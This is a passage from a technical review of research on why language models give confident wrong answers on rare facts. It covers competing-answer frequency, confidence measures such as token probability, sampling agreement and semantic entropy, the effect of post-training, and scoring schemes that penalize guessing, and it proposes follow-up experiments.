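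Success on puzzles might not carry over to rare facts. Zhang and colleagues prompted two older models to reason step by step. On NQ-Swap, where the answer is in the prompt, accuracy rose by 10.7 points for Llama-2-7B-chat and 6.9 points for Mistral-7B. On the time task, it fell by 1.0 and 2.5 points, respectively. A model can reread a prompt or work through a puzzle, but it can't deduce an arbitrary date it fails to recall. Models trained to reason may search their memory more effectively, so these results might not apply to them.

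### A fact's own frequency and its competitor's

Research on how often facts appear in training text predates the work on overshadowing. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2023), Cheongwoong Kang and Jaesik Choi also considered competing answers. They found that models tend to prefer words that often appear with the subject, even when the correct word appears with it less often.

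The first study is about a fact's own frequency, and the second is closer to overshadowing because it includes the frequency of a wrong answer. Much of the later work, including *From Data to Knowledge*, *Dreaming Up Authors* and *Predictable Confabulations*, measures only the fact's own frequency or a rough substitute for it. These studies support the general claim that models know less about rare things, but not the more specific claim that a common competing answer makes the problem worse.

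The random-token experiments could not separate the two kinds of frequency either, because the rare fact's own count never changed. With an open corpus, researchers could estimate both effects from many pairs of facts. With n mentions of the rare fact and m of the dominant one, they could fit

$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{HR}}{1-\mathrm{HR}} = a + b\ln m - c\ln n$$

If only the ratio matters, b and c should be equal. If the competitor has no effect, b should be zero. The toy model of training on two greetings suggests that b lies between zero and c, because adding rare examples helps beyond changing the ratio.

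The researchers would have to choose each competitor before questioning the model, to avoid the problem with OLMo's journalists and actresses. They would also need to count different wordings of the same fact. Even then, a relationship between counts and errors might have another cause. Facts about famous people, for example, are more frequent but also appear in more varied contexts, which may make them easier to recall.

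Kandpal and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by retraining a model without some of the documents that supported particular answers. The retrained model did worse on the corresponding questions, which suggests that the documents themselves made a difference. To test for overshadowing, researchers could instead replace documents about the competitor with unrelated text and keep those about the rare fact. If the model then answered more questions about the rare fact correctly, the competitor would be a cause of the errors.

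## Whether the errors are confident

Error counts do not show how sure a model was of its wrong answers. This matters because software that monitors a model's probabilities can flag an uncertain answer for checking, but it will miss a wrong answer whose probability is as high as that of many correct ones.

### Measures of confidence

The most direct measure is the probability of the answer, but researchers calculate it differently when an answer has several tokens. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, use only the first token's probability, or its lead over the second most probable token. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, average over the whole answer. (They are a different group from the researchers behind PhantomCircuit.) For an answer of T tokens, their measure is the geometric mean

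$$\bar{p} = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_T)^{1/T}$$

where each p is a token's probability given everything before it. For answers of more than one token, this is usually higher than the probability of the whole answer. If a four-token answer has an average of 95%, its total probability is 0.95⁴, or 81%.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answer recurs. An answer with a total probability of 95% will appear in all of ten random samples about 60% of the time, while one with a total probability of 70% will do so only about 3% of the time. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping samples that mean the same thing, such as "31 December" and "New Year's Eve". The entropy is low when nearly all samples share a meaning and high when they are spread over many meanings.

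Stated confidence is what a model writes about how sure it is of its answer, such as "I'm 90% sure". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) counts any answer as confident if it doesn't express uncertainty. By that definition, a plain "Year" is confident whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%.

Many papers define hallucination without requiring confidence. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Even this group mixes two ideas, since a plausible answer can have a low probability. Of the 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work. Zhang and colleagues (2025) define hallucinations as unfaithful or nonfactual statements, which may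 or may not be confident.

Under greedy decoding, HR does not show whether the errors are confident, because it counts wrong answers whatever their probability. If the model instead samples from its unadjusted probabilities, HR estimates the average probability of the dominant answer on rare prompts. An HR of 95% would then mean high confidence on average. An HR of 50% could mean that the model is certain of the wrong answer on half the prompts, or that it gives the wrong answer a probability of about 50% on all of them.

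### What the overshadowing studies report

In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B before each answer whether they were confident in it. The models answered no before between 0% and 5.3% of their errors, depending on the task. On the time task, the figures were 0.6% for Llama and 2.2% for Mistral. The paper does not report the probabilities of the wrong answers.

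This is a weak test because a model that always reports being confident scores zero, even if it is no more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. This assumes that the figures, which the paper calls "prediction accuracy" without defining it, count only errors. They probably do, since a Llama model that always reported being confident would otherwise have scored about 41% on the time task, its share of correct answers. The wording was also confusing, since the model was told to give the intended answer only if it was not confident.

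The same paper tested a method in which a model samples several responses and selects the most consistent one. Llama's accuracy fell from 41.4% to 40.2% on the time task and from 20.8% to 16.4% on random tokens, and Mistral's also fell on both. The errors were therefore probably not occasional slips that a few more samples would correct. But the method would also fail if a model gave the wrong answer a probability of 50% and the right one 30%, so these results don't show that the models were highly confident.

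The PhantomCircuit paper's pruning results include probabilities only for its four examples at an imbalance ratio of 5:1. In those examples, the full model assigned the wrong answer an average probability of 63%. The model was already recovering from the error at that point, so it may have been more confident earlier.

### How confident a strong competitor could make a model

At an imbalance ratio of P:1, a model that ignores the distinguishing token and matches the frequencies in its training data gives the dominant answer a probability of P/(P + 1), which is 95% at 19:1 and about 99% at 100:1. Imbalance alone could therefore produce very confident errors, even in a model whose probabilities are accurate overall. At 100:1, such a model gets about 100 of every 101 greetings right. If a longer shared context made the model use the distinguishing token less, it would raise the wrong answer's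 probability towards P/(P + 1).

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, provide some evidence that errors are harder to detect when a word's familiar meaning competes with the correct one. They study documents that give ordinary words a special meaning. In one contract, "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an exhibit. A model that sees a clause about trademarks but not the definition may answer as if the word had its usual, broader meaning.

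For a controlled test, they invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and wrote multiple-choice questions with four options. Some terms were common words with a new meaning, some were made-up words, and some kept their usual meaning. These are the error rates when the definition was missing:

| Type of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
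| Made-up word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word, usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Models make more errors on redefined common words than on made-up words, even though made-up words are rarer. A made-up word has no established meaning to compete with the new one, so this difference suggests that the errors come partly from competition between meanings, not just from missing information.

DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong when it gave its most probable answer. Wu and Xiao sampled ten more answers to each question. In 93 of the 229 cases (41%), all ten samples repeated the same wrong answer. An answer needs a probability of about 93% to have an even chance of appearing in all ten samples, so many of these errors were probably confident. Taking a majority vote over the ten samples left 65% of the errors on redefined words uncorrected, compared with 43% of those on words with their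 usual meaning.

The researchers also tested whether low confidence could identify the errors. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks less certain than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On redefined words, AUROC was 0.56 for agreement between samples and 0.46 for stated confidence. On the other two types of term, these two measures and a related one scored between 0.60 and 0.72.

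This differs from overshadowing because the model had never seen the special meaning. Providing the definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%, so most of the errors came from missing information. Some of the questions may also have been faulty, since a language model drafted the answer key. One author reviewed 27 questions, most of them chosen because two checking models had disagreed, and judged 14 invalid or unsupported by the source. Removing those 14 left the count of repeated errors at 93.

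Simhi and colleagues tested whether models can also be confidently wrong about facts they know. They used the six-answer test from their 2024 study to identify facts that Llama, Mistral and Gemma models knew. When they changed the text around the question, for instance by telling the model to be accurate, the models answered incorrectly on 4% to 14% of those facts. Mistral-7B had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but it answered "Pacific Ocean" after being told to be factual and precise.

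Between 9% and 43% of these errors were high-certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. "High" means above the cut-off that best separated correct answers from errors. That cut-off may be well below 95%. The high-certainty errors were more consistent than the rest. For Mistral-7B on one question set, the high-certainty errors under two different kinds of prompt overlapped by 41%, compared with 14% for random samples of the same number of errors.

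Another experiment supports the claim that the known facts were stored in the models. The researchers shifted a model's internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers, without giving it any new information. This corrected 13–21% of errors on known facts but only 5–7% of errors on unknown facts.

So a model can give a confident wrong answer even when it can also produce the right one, as overshadowing requires. But the study does not show that a common competing answer caused the errors. "Pacific Ocean" could be one, since the best-known ocean trench, the Mariana Trench, is there, but nobody counted how often the two answers appear in Mistral's training data. The researchers also provoked the errors deliberately, so ordinary errors may have different causes.

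### Post-training

Simhi and colleagues found that post-training makes a model's errors more confident. Post-training turns a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant by training it on example answers and then rewarding better responses. In the base version of Mistral-7B, about 20% of the errors on known facts had a probability of at least 50%, while in the post-trained version about 20% had a probability of at least 90%.

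Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They took each model's most probable answer and called it confident if the average token probability was at least 95%. The last two columns of this table follow from their counts:

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Confident answers that were right, base | Confident answers that were right, post-trained |
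|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96% | 77% |

The base models were right about as often as their probabilities implied. After post-training, the models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors. The number of confident correct answers also rose (from 2,378 to 4,133 for Mistral-7B), but not enough to maintain accuracy on confident answers.

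These multiples are uncertain because the paper's tables conflict. The number of confident errors for Qwen3-8B rises 35-fold in one table (from 50 to 1,768) and tenfold in another (from 92 to 924). Post-training lowers Mistral-7B's overall accuracy in one table and raises it in another. But the number of confident errors rises sharply in all of these tables.

Confident errors increased with each stage of training in Tülu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers published the intermediate models. The base model made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on human or automated preferences between responses, and 852 after training with rewards for answers that a program could verify.

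Preference training can increase confident errors without teaching the model any new facts. When Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the same preference data for eight epochs, confident errors rose to 2,409. The model made 1,559 when they limited how far training could raise the preferred response above the rejected one.

When they removed the chat format, three post-trained models still made more confident errors than their base models, but only 15% to 51% of the increase remained. Much of the increase therefore seems to depend on prompts in the format that post-training taught the models to expect. These results do not support their conclusion that changes to the parameters, and not the chat format, explain most of the increase.

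Confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Page views measure the subject's popularity but, like many of the corpus studies, leave out the competing answer. Some errors do look like overshadowing. One model named Ian Fleming as the author of John le Carré's *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Loved Me*, whose title starts with the same three words.

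Many of the other errors may reflect missing knowledge. In more than a third of the confident errors, the correct answer's token ranked below 50th. In the PhantomCircuit examples, by contrast, the rare answer ranked second in three cases out of four.

When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers for each confident error, the same wrong answer recurred in 68.4% of cases. Their sampling method made repetition more likely, because it drew only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. A token with a probability of at least 90% was therefore always chosen, and an answer with an average token probability of 95% usually consists mostly of such tokens.

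The semantic entropy result is more informative because it compares correct and incorrect answers. Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for post-trained ones, so disagreement between samples was almost useless for detecting errors after post-training.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues give two reasons for errors, with different implications for confidence. The first is that some facts appear only once in training, which sets a minimum error rate. These errors need not be confident. A well-calibrated model that knows nothing about someone's birthday should give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, which is consistent with DeepSeek-V3's three different answers.

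Their second argument is about why a model would guess instead of declining to answer. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train models to guess.

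They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, a right answer should earn 1 point and a wrong answer should lose 3. A guess with a 60% chance of being right would then lose 0.6 points on average, while one with an 80% chance would gain 0.2. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting expressions of uncertainty separately from confident errors, which is compatible with this proposal.

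Evidence on post-training suggests that scoring is not the only cause of confident errors. In Tülu 3, confident errors quadrupled after training on example answers, before any stage that rewarded responses. The later increase from 621 to 852 is more consistent with scoring as a cause, because it occurred in a stage that rewarded answers a program marked correct.

Penalties also work only if the model's confidence reflects its accuracy. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability to the wrong answer because of a common competitor. By its own estimate, answering earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points on average, so it should answer, but doing so loses it 3 points. Training with such penalties might eventually correct the estimate, but changing the instructions alone may not. When Huang and colleagues told a Llama model to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident, it made only 5.6% fewer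 confident errors and lost about a third of its confident correct answers.

### Linking confidence to P and L

A strong competitor, post-training and scoring could therefore affect different measures. A competitor can determine which wrong answer a model gives and make that answer probable even in a base model. Post-training can raise that probability further, with or without a competitor. Scoring that rewards guessing favors answers stated without hedging, even when the model's answer changes from one sample to the next.

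None of these studies measures how confidence changes with P or L. Zhang and colleagues varied both but did not report probabilities, and PhantomCircuit reports four probabilities, all at one ratio. Simhi and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Wu and Xiao measured confidence, but not the frequency of a competing answer or the length of the shared context.

Researchers could fill this gap by adding overshadowing data to a base model's training, with imbalance ratios (P) of 1, 5, 19 and 100 and several values of L, and then repeating Tülu 3's published post-training stages. For the base model and after each stage, they would record the probability of the dominant answer on every rare prompt, how often that answer appears in ten samples, and whether the model expresses doubt. If the base model already gave wrong answers a probability near P/(P + 1), competition from the dominant answer would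 be enough to explain their confidence. If the probabilities were much lower in the base model and rose only during post-training, post-training would be the main cause.

To test the effect of scoring, the researchers could run the final stage twice, once with no penalty for wrong answers and once with a 3-point penalty. "I don't know" would score zero both times. The penalty should make the model express doubt more often on rare prompts, but it would help with overshadowing only if the model expressed doubt more often when the dominant answer was wrong than when it was right.
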